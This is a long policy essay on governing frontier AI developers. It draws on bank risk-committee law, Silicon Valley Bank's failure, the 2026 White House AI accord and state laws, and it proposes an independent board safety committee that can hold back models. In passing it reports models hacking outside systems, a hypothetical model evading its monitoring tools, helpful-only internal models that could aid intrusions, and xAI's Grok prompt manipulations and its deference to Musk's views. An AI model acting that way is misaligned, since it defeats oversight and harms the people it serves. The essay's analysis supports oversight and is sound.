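SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and its shareholders have even less access to the courts. Its bylaws use a Texas law that lets companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the stock before they sue on the company's behalf. At the offering price of $135 a share, 3% of SpaceX was worth about $53 billion. Shareholders of a listed Delaware PBC need $2 million of stock to sue to enforce its public benefit duty. SpaceX shareholders can combine their holdings, but the only person besides Musk with more than 3% in the prospectus's ownership table was Antonio Gracias, who sits on SpaceX's board and would be a likely defendant.

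Texas also lets companies restrict shareholder proposals. At SpaceX, a shareholder making a proposal must have held either $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares for six months, and must solicit holders of at least 67% of the votes. Musk holds more than 80% of the votes, so nobody can meet the last condition without soliciting him.

SpaceX's bylaws require most shareholder disputes to go to the Texas Business Court, or to arbitration in Houston if that court can't take them. Shareholders give up jury trials and can't sue as a group unless SpaceX agrees. Anyone who challenges an arbitration award in court must file under seal as far as the law allows. Even a shareholder who proved that Musk had misused xAI's models might therefore be unable to make the evidence public.

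## Silicon Valley Bank and the rules on bank risk committees

Limits on founder voting power affect who elects a company's directors, but not how those directors oversee the company. Bank law covers both by having regulators vet a bank's large owners and by requiring large banks to have a board risk committee and a chief risk officer who reports to it. Silicon Valley Bank had such a committee and still collapsed in March 2023.

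### Why bank law reaches into the boardroom

When a bank fails, its shareholders can lose only what they invested, and other people pay much of the cost. The government insures deposits, generally up to $250,000 per customer at each bank, so most depositors have little reason to check what the bank does with their money.

Suppose a bank has $92 of deposits and $8 of shareholders' money, and it makes a bet that is equally likely to gain or lose $20. If the bet succeeds, the shareholders gain $20. If it fails, they lose their $8 and the deposit insurance fund covers the other $12. The bet gains nothing on average, but the shareholders gain an average of $6. Directors who loyally served the shareholders might therefore approve it, so fiduciary duty alone doesn't protect the public.

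Shareholders of an AI developer are in a similar position, because they would profit from a risky release while others would bear most of the harm from a serious accident. Bank rules target recklessness more than capture, but both are easier when the board doesn't know what executives are doing.

### What large banks must do

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for large banks, which it did in Regulation YY. According to the eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies*, a bank's parent company must have a board committee that deals only with risk if it has at least $100 billion in assets. The committee must meet at least quarterly, keep records of its decisions and report directly to the full board.

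The chair cannot have worked for the company in the past three years or be a close relative of a recent executive officer. At least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm.

The company must also appoint a chief risk officer with that kind of experience, who monitors whether the business stays within its risk limits. This officer reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive, so the chief executive cannot legally keep a warning from the committee. The officer's pay must also be consistent with giving an objective assessment, so a trader's bonus, for example, would be a poor model. But the regulation does not let the officer veto the chief executive's decisions, and it sets no deadline for filling a vacancy in the post.

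The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has its own "heightened standards." It adopted them in 2014 for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. As the Federal Register (2025) explains, they divide responsibility among three "lines of defense":

- Business units, such as lending and trading desks, take risks and must manage them.
- Independent risk management monitors those risks and reports serious problems to the chief executive and the board.
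- Internal audit checks whether the business units and the risk managers are doing their jobs, and reports to the board's audit committee.

The standards also require banks to have a process for telling the OCC when they breach their risk limits, which makes it harder for executives and directors to ignore a breach together. The standards did not apply to Silicon Valley Bank, which the Federal Reserve supervised.

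### How Silicon Valley Bank failed

The Federal Reserve published a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure in April 2023. The Federal Reserve was partly judging its own work, and its *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that staff wrote the review with hindsight and in less than seven weeks. Still, they had access to internal records that outsiders rarely see.

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited the money they had raised from investors. It put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The bank had a limit on how much a jump in rates could reduce its long-run value, and it had breached that limit on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*.

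In April 2022 managers responded to the breach by assuming that depositors would leave their money in the bank longer. The bank's model then showed less risk, although the bank held the same bonds. Around the same time, managers were removing hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates.

The managers also changed the assumptions in the bank's tests of whether it could pay depositors in a crisis. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the part of the review that covers governance, puts the shortfall over 30 days at about $18 billion at the end of August. The changes, made in October, cut the amount the test required by about $13 billion. The reviewers could not tell what the managers intended, but the managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and stock returns, with no measure of risk.

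The risk committee more than doubled its number of meetings, to 18, according to Banking Dive. Managers reported the breaches of the interest-rate limit to the committee, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew about them. The board's statement of acceptable risk covered only short-term income, so the breaches did not show up there.

The bank also spent most of 2022 without a chief risk officer. Supervisors and the bank had concluded that the previous one lacked the experience for a large institution. She left in April, and the search for a successor lasted until December. A committee of senior risk officers filled in, but in August many of them were new and still learning about the bank.

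Clifford Rossi, a former risk chief at a Citigroup division, said in ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) that his own post had been empty for eight months before he joined in 2007. His example makes SVB's vacancy less unusual, but it is not reassuring, because Citigroup needed a government rescue the following year. Rossi was also struck by how little risk-management expertise the committee's members seemed to have.

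The vacancy probably did not cause the failure. The bank had breached its interest-rate limit for years while the post was filled, and managers began removing the hedges before the officer left. The bigger problem was that executives could breach a limit, report the breach and carry on.

### Why the supervisors didn't stop it

The supervisors saw many of the problems. In November 2021 they issued six findings about the bank's ability to meet withdrawals. In May 2022 they issued three more, on the board, the risk program and internal audit, and called for immediate attention to all three. In August they downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

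None of this forced the bank to change quickly. Supervisors could have cited the missing risk officer as a violation of Regulation YY, but they decided not to because the bank was looking for one. They spent more than seven months drafting an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

The Federal Reserve attributes the delays partly to politics. A 2018 law led it to raise the threshold for its stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion, which postponed that supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Supervisors also told the reviewers they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Between 2017 and 2020, the hours scheduled for supervising the bank fell by more than 40%, even though the bank was growing.

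One witness argued instead that supervision had come to resemble management consulting, and that examiners should focus on the core financial risks that destroyed the bank (House Oversight Committee, 2023). The record partly supports him. Examiners noticed weaknesses in the bank's handling of interest rates in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a formal finding on them until November 2022. But they were also slow to act on bad governance, because the bank's profits looked good.

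On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank on March 10. Federal officials then protected all its depositors, including those with balances above the insurance limit. The failure cost the insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to beSpacific.

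### Wells Fargo's growth cap

The Federal Reserve had treated Wells Fargo much more harshly. Under pressure to meet sales targets, the bank's employees may have opened as many as 3.5 million accounts without customers' authorization. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond the roughly $1.95 trillion in assets it had at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and risk management. The bank also agreed to replace four directors.

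Wells Fargo already had a chief risk officer, but its independent directors reported in 2017 that the risk officer inside the division that opened the accounts had answered mainly to the head of that division. A direct reporting line to the board's committee is meant to prevent this kind of arrangement.

The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025, after more than seven years. By then the bank had a new chief executive and had rebuilt much of its risk management. Nobody can say how much of this it would have done without the cap, and seven years is a long time to fix a company's governance. But under the cap, delay cost the bank money, whereas Silicon Valley Bank could leave findings open and keep growing.

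A growth cap would have suited Silicon Valley Bank especially well because growth was its main problem. In April 2020 examiners wrote that its independent risk function lacked authority, tools and resources, yet rated its management satisfactory. If the examiners had stopped the bank from growing until it fixed those weaknesses, it would have taken in far fewer of the deposits that customers later withdrew.

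For an AI developer, the closest equivalent would be a limit on the computing power it may use to train new models until it fixes its governance. A limit on sales would be weaker, because the developer could still use its models privately.

Such a cap would also give officials a lot of power. The Federal Reserve decided when Wells Fargo's governance was good enough, and an administration could keep a similar cap on a developer that had refused to help with surveillance. A statute could reduce this danger by requiring officials to list the required changes when they impose the cap, and by letting a court lift it once an independent reviewer confirmed that the developer had made them.

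### Do independent risk officers reduce losses?

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored just over 70 large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, using measures such as the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's. Companies with higher scores before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year also predicted less exposure to extreme losses in the next.

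Whom the chief risk officer reports to may matter too. In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid compared American banks during 2007 and 2008. Banks where the officer reported directly to the board had higher stock returns and returns on equity than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else.

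But cautious banks may be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers. For a legislature, the better test is whether banks become safer when the law forces them to have such officers. *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel, Haubrich and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in risk at banks that the post-crisis law affected with changes at other banks. It found no evidence that requiring a risk committee and a chief risk officer made banks safer.

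*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2021), by Stulz, Tompkins, Williamson and colleagues, finds that adding a risk committee does not reduce a bank's risk on average. It argues that this is to be expected, because a committee helps a bank take the amount of risk its board wants, which may be a lot.

This is a serious problem for proposals to require safety committees at AI companies. If a founder controls the board and wants to release models quickly, a competent committee may just help him do it in a more orderly way. A law would have to set some limits itself, such as a ban on unlogged use of unreleased models, and require the committee to enforce them.

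### Looser rules in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, Regulation YY still had its $100 billion threshold and the same rules on committees and risk officers. The OCC has been moving away from detailed rules of this kind. In December 2025 it proposed raising the threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026) projects that this would reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to 8, while a legal update on Mondaq gives a reduction from 31 organizations to 5.

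The OCC argued in the Federal Register that the standards were so prescriptive that only the largest banks could justify the burden. Under the change, other banks could design systems to suit their own business, but the OCC could still apply the standards to a smaller bank that posed unusual risks. The OCC's (2026) list of final rules did not include the change as of early September.

The OCC abolished its recovery planning guidelines, under which large banks had to prepare for severe stress. It had set the asset threshold for the guidelines at $50 billion in 2016, raised it to $250 billion in 2018 and lowered it to $100 billion in 2024 (OCC, 2026). Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the agency, said the guidelines distracted banks from running a sound business (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

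In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation made it harder for examiners to criticize banks. The new standards focus examiners on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. A month later Gould limited the number of days examiners can spend at a bank (Sanneh 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*).

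The new focus might have helped examiners take Silicon Valley Bank's bonds more seriously. It might also have discouraged them from issuing the May 2022 findings about the bank's board and auditors, since the bank still looked healthy then. A similar standard would be riskier for AI developers. An executive could secretly use a model to gain power without causing any financial loss, so bad process may be the only warning of capture.

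These changes also show how easily an agency can weaken a check it wrote itself. The recovery-planning guidelines disappeared without a vote in Congress. A legislature that wanted a lasting check on AI developers would have to put the main duties in the statute.

### Applying the bank model to AI developers

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has argued for bringing bank-style risk management into AI companies. In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* (2023), he suggests ways for them to divide responsibility as banks do. A simple version might look like this:

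| | At a bank | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Business units | Lend and trade within limits | Train and release models within limits |
| Independent risk management | Monitors the limits and reports breaches | Tests models and reports dangerous results |
| Internal audit | Checks whether the risk controls work | Checks test records, security and access logs |

Schuett thinks this structure would reveal gaps that each team assumes another is covering. At OpenAI, for instance, the tools that monitor models' written reasoning were not running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. An auditor who compared the company's policies with its practice might have noticed this.

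*Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* argues that auditors could give the board an independent picture of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers. But it warns that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that auditors may lack the skill to recognize a bad practice. A law could make capture harder by requiring the board's approval to dismiss the head of audit, though this would do little at a company where one person controls the board.

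Regulation YY's rules on expertise, independence and reporting lines would be fairly easy to copy. An AI law should add a deadline for filling the risk officer's post. It should also bar developers from changing a safety test after a model fails it, unless the risk committee approves the change and records the reason. Otherwise, a developer could hide a danger by changing an assumption, as Silicon Valley Bank did.

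Federal law gives no agency the kind of access to AI developers that bank supervisors have to banks. The Federal Reserve assigned about 20 people to supervise Silicon Valley Bank after it passed $100 billion in assets, and the largest banks have examiners working on site. Without similar access, an AI regulator would depend on the company's own reports, which are least reliable when the people writing them have something to hide.

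Banks also have capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund do. Regulators can measure it and require more of it. They have no comparable measure of how dangerous an AI model is, and a developer can't set aside a reserve that would undo a cyberattack.

Finally, a bank needs a license, which regulators can revoke. They can close a failed bank on a Friday and have its customers' money available on Monday. If they closed an AI developer, someone would have to take charge of its models. If the government did, it would gain the power that the law was meant to keep any one group from having.

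Bank supervision also shows how officials can misuse less drastic powers. Banks and their customers have complained for years that examiners cited "reputation risk" to push banks into dropping lawful but unpopular clients, such as gun sellers and cryptocurrency firms. In April 2026 the OCC published a final rule prohibiting regulators from using reputation risk. Pressure from examiners is hard to challenge because supervisors normally keep their findings confidential. The public learned the full list of findings on Silicon Valley Bank only after it failed. Examiners at an AI developer would need some secrecy to protect the models, but a law could require them to put every demand in writing and send a copy to an inspector general or a court.

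## Board safety committees, from the White House accord to proposed law

The law requires large banks to have board risk committees. Six technology companies have promised to set up similar committees for AI, but no law requires them to. President Trump and six executives signed the promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

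### What the companies promised

The accord has four layers:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment of the controls.
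- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Most of this would be familiar to bank regulators, but the accord does not make it mandatory. It says companies "should" establish the four layers, and the signatories add that they are committed to doing so whether or not anyone requires it. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) also quotes the accord on possible legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

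Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it contains no penalties. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success in itself (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

On December 3, the companies agreed on deadlines. They are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls by December 31, and have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The board committee has the softest deadline. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will only "aim" to hold a committee meeting by January 31. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work.

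The accord also omits the most important power, which is the power to order a delay. A committee that must "ensure" that the company fixes problems could reasonably ask for one, but a chief executive who refused would not be breaking any rule. Director independence is also a weak protection, because stock exchanges generally treat directors as independent if they have no job at the company and take no large payments from it. A director who was elected only because of Zuckerberg's votes can pass that test.

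So far, none of the six companies appears to have created a model-safety committee because of the accord. OpenAI and Anthropic already had one, though only OpenAI's has a known power to halt a release. Nvidia's board set up a committee in November, but for national security and export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia’s board sets up an export control committee after Huang’s exit*). Those subjects have more to do with where Nvidia sells its chips than with how AI models behave.

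### What binding law already requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The plan has to describe the company's "internal governance practices," but the company decides what those are. It could assign oversight to a board committee or to one executive who reports to the founder.

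SB 53 affects boards mainly through its whistleblower rules. A large developer must give employees who work on safety an anonymous way to report serious dangers. It must share their reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone the reporting employee accuses. Directors therefore get some information that the chief executive hasn't prepared for them, though the law doesn't require them to act on it.

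New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to name senior staff responsible for compliance, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The act creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, but it doesn't require a board committee.

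The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is much more specific about who does what. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to divide responsibility for "systemic risk," meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. A board committee or another independent body oversees the company's risk management. Executives such as the head of research own the risks their work creates. Someone who doesn't run the business lines that create the risks, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks, and internal auditors check the company's risk management. The company must give all these people enough money, information and computing power.

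Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign. But developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which also binds Meta. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue and order them to restrict or recall a model in Europe, powers that the code's board committee does not have.

### Proposals in Washington

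Members of Congress proposed several plans for frontier AI in 2026, including the FRONTIER Act and Senator Mark Warner's bill for an AI Safety Board. Another, mentioned in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Congress had enacted none of them by early December. The administration wasn't pushing for legislation, and its AI task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting in October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force has 120 days, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle the government's approach.

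The companies' proposals rely more on government than on directors. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, stresses that only the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and deep expertise in weapons of mass destruction. These resources are a good reason to have officials test models, because no board committee could match them.

Amodei went further in November in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law that requires risk assessments and outside testing, places evaluators inside the companies, and lets the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This delay would slow the stage of development in which a few insiders could gain the most from a model nobody else has. But the government would hold the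 power to block training, even if it wanted the model for itself.

| | Does it reach the board? | Does it name a responsible officer? | Who can stop a model? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Yes, through an independent committee | No | Nobody | Voluntary |
| SB 53 | Only through safety complaints | No | Nobody | In force |
| RAISE Act | No | No | Nobody | In force from January 2027 |
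| EU code | Yes, through a committee or similar body | Yes, for each type of responsibility | The European Commission, in the EU | Voluntary, but backed by a binding act |
| Amodei's plan | Not among its main measures | Not among its main measures | The government | An outline, not a bill |

None of these gives a company's own directors a legal right to hold back a model. Fan and Nguyen's proposal to write safety committees into corporate law comes closer.

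### The duty to monitor

Delaware's courts already expect directors to monitor safety. Under the 1996 *Caremark* decision, directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious legal problems to their attention, and they must not ignore the problems it reports. For years shareholders almost never won these cases, because they had to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty and weren't just careless.

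*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made such claims more realistic. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and in 2015 listeria in its products killed three people. A shareholder obtained the board's records and found no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers had to report on it. Managers had known of contamination for years, but the minutes didn't show that they had told the board. The company argued that it had followed federal food rules and that inspectors had visited its plants. Delaware's Supreme Court replied that this didn't show the directors themselves were monitoring the one risk that could destroy the company, and let the case go ahead.

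Two years later the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Taking the shareholders' allegations as true, as courts do on a motion to dismiss, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn found that no board committee had been responsible for airplane safety and that the audit committee had dealt mostly with financial risks. She also found that after the first crash, the board had treated the reports about the plane largely as a public relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing.

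An AI developer's board that never discussed model safety would be in a similar position. But it could meet the duty fairly easily by setting up a committee that meets regularly and follows up on warnings. The duty doesn't require the committee to make good decisions or to have any power over a release. Delaware judges have also been much more willing to find a breach when a company broke the law than when it took a business risk that went badly, and few laws yet make it illegal to release a dangerous model.

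A statute would therefore strengthen the duty. If the law required a safety committee with certain powers, directors who knowingly left it without staff would be ignoring a legal obligation, which is much closer to bad faith. Executives could be liable too, because the Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers have a duty to monitor the areas they manage. This would give SpaceX shareholders little help, because the company is incorporated in Texas and its bylaws keep most of them from suing.

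### What Boeing's safety committee achieved

Boeing's board created an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, five months after the second crash. The company also set up a safety organization to report to the committee. In the settlement, Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience and to appoint an ombudsperson for employees who do safety work on the regulator's behalf.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX flown by Alaska Airlines because workers in Boeing's factory had removed four bolts and nobody had put them back. Seven weeks later, experts convened by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other staff on safety. Some employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. The FAA capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month until October 2025.

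Boeing's directors heard more about safety in 2024 than in 2018, and the committee may have prevented accidents that nobody can count. But the directors heard mostly from managers, who were out of touch with the factory. The FAA's limit on production, not the committee, forced Boeing to slow down.

At an AI company, the equivalent of the missing bolts might be a monitoring tool that someone forgot to switch on. Directors who meet a few times a year won't notice unless they have their own people to check.

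### A committee with legal powers

A better law would start with who appoints the committee. It could require every large developer, defined by thresholds like SB 53's, to have a committee of three directors who don't work for the company, own its shares or do business with it. A court would screen the company's nominees for independence from the founders, large investors and the government. If one person or group controlled most of the votes, the other shareholders would choose among the approved candidates. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation could keep choosing directors, subject to the same court screening.

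Members would serve one four-year term, so none of them would need to please anyone to be reappointed. Only a court could remove them, for misconduct or incapacity, and the court would fill any seat left empty for 60 days. The Federal Trade Commission took a similar approach in 2019 when it settled a privacy case against Facebook, now Meta. It made the company create an independent privacy committee of the board and restricted how members could be removed, so Zuckerberg could not simply dismiss them.

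The committee would have to review a model before the company did any of the following:

- released a model substantially more capable than its existing ones
- put such a model into wide use inside the company
- sent the model's weights to anyone outside
- relaxed a safety limit, or changed a test that the model had failed

Internal use has to be on the list because someone who captured the company might never release the model. The committee would decide in advance which test results count as "substantially more capable," because executives would otherwise call every new model merely an upgrade. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a set of recommendations for a single large AI program, suggests that the program's board approve "red lines" on how much authority AI systems have in speeding up research. A company's committee could do the same, for example by requiring a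 review before a model may change its successor's training without a person approving each step.

Committee members could see anything relevant, including raw test results, incident reports, access logs and the model itself. Any employee could talk to them without asking a manager. The company would pay for the committee to have perhaps ten engineers and lawyers, whom only the committee could hire and dismiss, and a guaranteed amount of computing power for running its own tests. Audit committees already work partly like this under federal law, since they choose the outside auditor and can hire advisers at the company's expense. The safety auditor required by the accord should answer to the safety committee in the same way.

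Once its staff confirmed they had the information they needed, the committee would have 30 days to decide, with one 30-day extension. If it didn't vote in time, the company could go ahead. A majority could hold the model back for up to 90 days and could renew the hold only with new written findings.

Suppose the staff have everything they need by March 10. Their tests show that the model can get past its monitoring tools, and on April 9 two of the three members vote for a 90-day hold. The committee can lift the hold early if the engineers fix the problem in May. If they don't, the hold ends on July 8 unless the committee can point to something new, such as a failed repair.

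Neither the chief executive nor the full board could override a hold. Otherwise, a founder who controlled the board would also control the committee's decisions. The company could appeal to a court, which would review only whether the committee had stayed within its powers and had evidence for its findings. Government officials could give the committee information, but they couldn't order it to approve or block anything. To stop a release themselves, they would need a separate statute and would have to defend their decision publicly.

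A federal law would be the safest way to impose these requirements, because it is unclear how much one state can legally require of companies incorporated in another.

### Would it cost too much time?

Sixty days is a long time in a business where a model can lose its lead within months. A hold could also hurt users, for example by delaying a model that is better at finding security flaws before criminals do. The committee's staff could shorten the delay by testing the model while the company is still finishing it. The law could also let the company ship urgent security fixes at once and have the committee review them afterward.

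OpenAI's experience is mildly encouraging. Its safety committee has delayed models and, according to its chair, met no resistance. The objection is strongest if a foreign rival is only weeks behind. Committee members should be free to consider that, but executives should have to show evidence that a rival is close, because they can always claim that one is.

The staff could also stall by asking for one more test, so the company should be able to ask the court to start the time limit.

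### Who would be liable?

Once a committee has approved a model, executives can blame the committee for any disaster the model causes. Members may fear being sued whatever they decide, and good candidates may refuse to serve. The statute should provide that the committee's approval is not a defense for the company or its executives, who know the model best and profit from it. Members should be liable only if they acted in bad faith or had a hidden interest in the outcome.

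This leaves members with little to lose financially from a lazy approval. Publishing their votes and reasons a year later, with dangerous details removed, would at least put their reputations at risk. Large damages would be a poor substitute because insurers might pay them, as they paid Boeing's settlement, and a director who feared ruin might block every model.

### Could managers still keep it in the dark?

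On the day of the White House accord, Basu noted, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board safety committee with its own staff and direct contact with employees would probably have had a better chance of hearing those warnings. But it would still depend on the company's engineers to explain unfamiliar systems, and its staff might hope to be hired by the people they were checking.

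A ban on taking a job with the company for two years afterward would help with the second problem. The first is harder because the committee couldn't review a model that a few executives had trained in secret. The committee would need records of how the company used its computing power, so that committee staff could ask about any large unreported training run.

Research on banks is another reason for caution, since their risk committees don't seem to reduce risk on average. A committee that can stop a release against the board's wishes might do better, but nobody has tested one at an AI company whose founder was determined to go ahead.

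### Capture of the committee and its rules

Companies can capture a rule by writing it. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) describes reports that Zuckerberg drafted the accord himself. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said he started thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. Unsurprisingly, the accord doesn't limit a controlling founder. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are meanwhile planning their own standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If a statute required committees to apply industry standards, these three companies could end up setting the standards for their own reviews.

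Large developers might also welcome a law that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture." The charge is weaker against a committee of three directors and ten staff. Startups below the threshold wouldn't need one, and it would cost perhaps 2% or 3% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

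Capture by the government is the greater danger. Staff at the federal center that tests AI models, which is meant to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The leaders of Trump's AI task force have warned developers that they won't tolerate late reports or "inadequate corrective action," although no rule defines either. An administration could put similar pressure on committee members, perhaps by threatening an investigation unless they delayed a particular company's model.

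The design limits what such pressure could achieve. Members could delay a model, but they couldn't decide what it was trained to do, hand it to an agency or give anyone access to it. The company could challenge an improper hold in court, and the members would have to put their reasons in writing. Even so, a few months' delay could badly hurt a company that was raising money, and some executives would rather do the government a favor than wait for a judge. The law should require members and their staff to tell the court about any contact from officials about a pending review. The court would publish these reports once the review was over.

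## Who inside the company may use and alter the models: xAI's Grok

A power to stop releases does little to constrain employees and executives, who already have the model. They can use stronger or less restricted versions than customers get, before and after a release. They can also change a public model's instructions or secretly train it to favor someone.

Public models refuse many harmful requests. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that developers often keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request. Internal models may also be able to read the company's private code and start training runs. If an executive asked for help breaking into a rival's network, the public model would probably refuse, but the helpful-only version might help.

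Insiders can have a model to themselves for months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Recent delays have been shorter. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, for six weeks before announcing it in April 2026.

### What happened to Grok

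Grok is xAI's chatbot, which also answers questions on Elon Musk's social network, X. It follows a system prompt, written instructions given to the model before each conversation. Changing the prompt doesn't require retraining the model and can affect every user at once.

In February 2025, Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An X user called Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of it, VentureBeat reported. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, and xAI removed it, according to Fortune (2025). Babuschkin said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. The more serious problem was that one person could change Grok's public answers about the company's owner.

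It happened again on May 14, when Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours. Newsday (2025) reported that xAI said an employee had changed the prompt in violation of its policies. BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reported that the change had skipped the normal code review.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts, adding checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and setting up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It did not explain how the employee had got such extensive access, as heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* noted. These were sensible fixes, but the February incident had exposed the same weakness three months earlier.

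In July, xAI itself told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Users could read the new instruction because xAI now published its prompts. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, and xAI deleted another recent instruction that had encouraged politically incorrect claims. The new review process could not have prevented any of this if the people in charge wanted the changes.

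The same month, users saw in the reasoning displayed by a new model, Grok 4, that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering some sensitive political questions. xAI called the behavior unintended and said it came from the model's knowledge of who had made it, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. xAI then changed the prompt to tell Grok to reach its own conclusions. If xAI's explanation is right, nobody had ordered the behavior, so no approval rule would have stopped it. Outsiders couldn't check the explanation, because the cause was in the trained model and not in the published prompt.

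They had the same difficulty that November, when Grok ranked Musk above famous athletes and thinkers. Musk said users had manipulated Grok with their questions.

Outsiders exposed the February, May and July incidents because they could see Grok's answers. Nobody outside the company would notice similar changes to a version that only a few executives used.

### Proposed rules on access

In their report on coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended that developers publish rules for how their models behave, audit the models for hidden loyalties, and give more than a small group access to the most capable ones. Later proposals cover internal access in more detail.

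One rule would require more than one person to approve sensitive actions, such as changing a public model's prompt, copying its weights or using a helpful-only version. *AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes several levels of access based on what each person needs, supervised by an internal board. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls for strict controls on who can access the training process, with no exception for executives.

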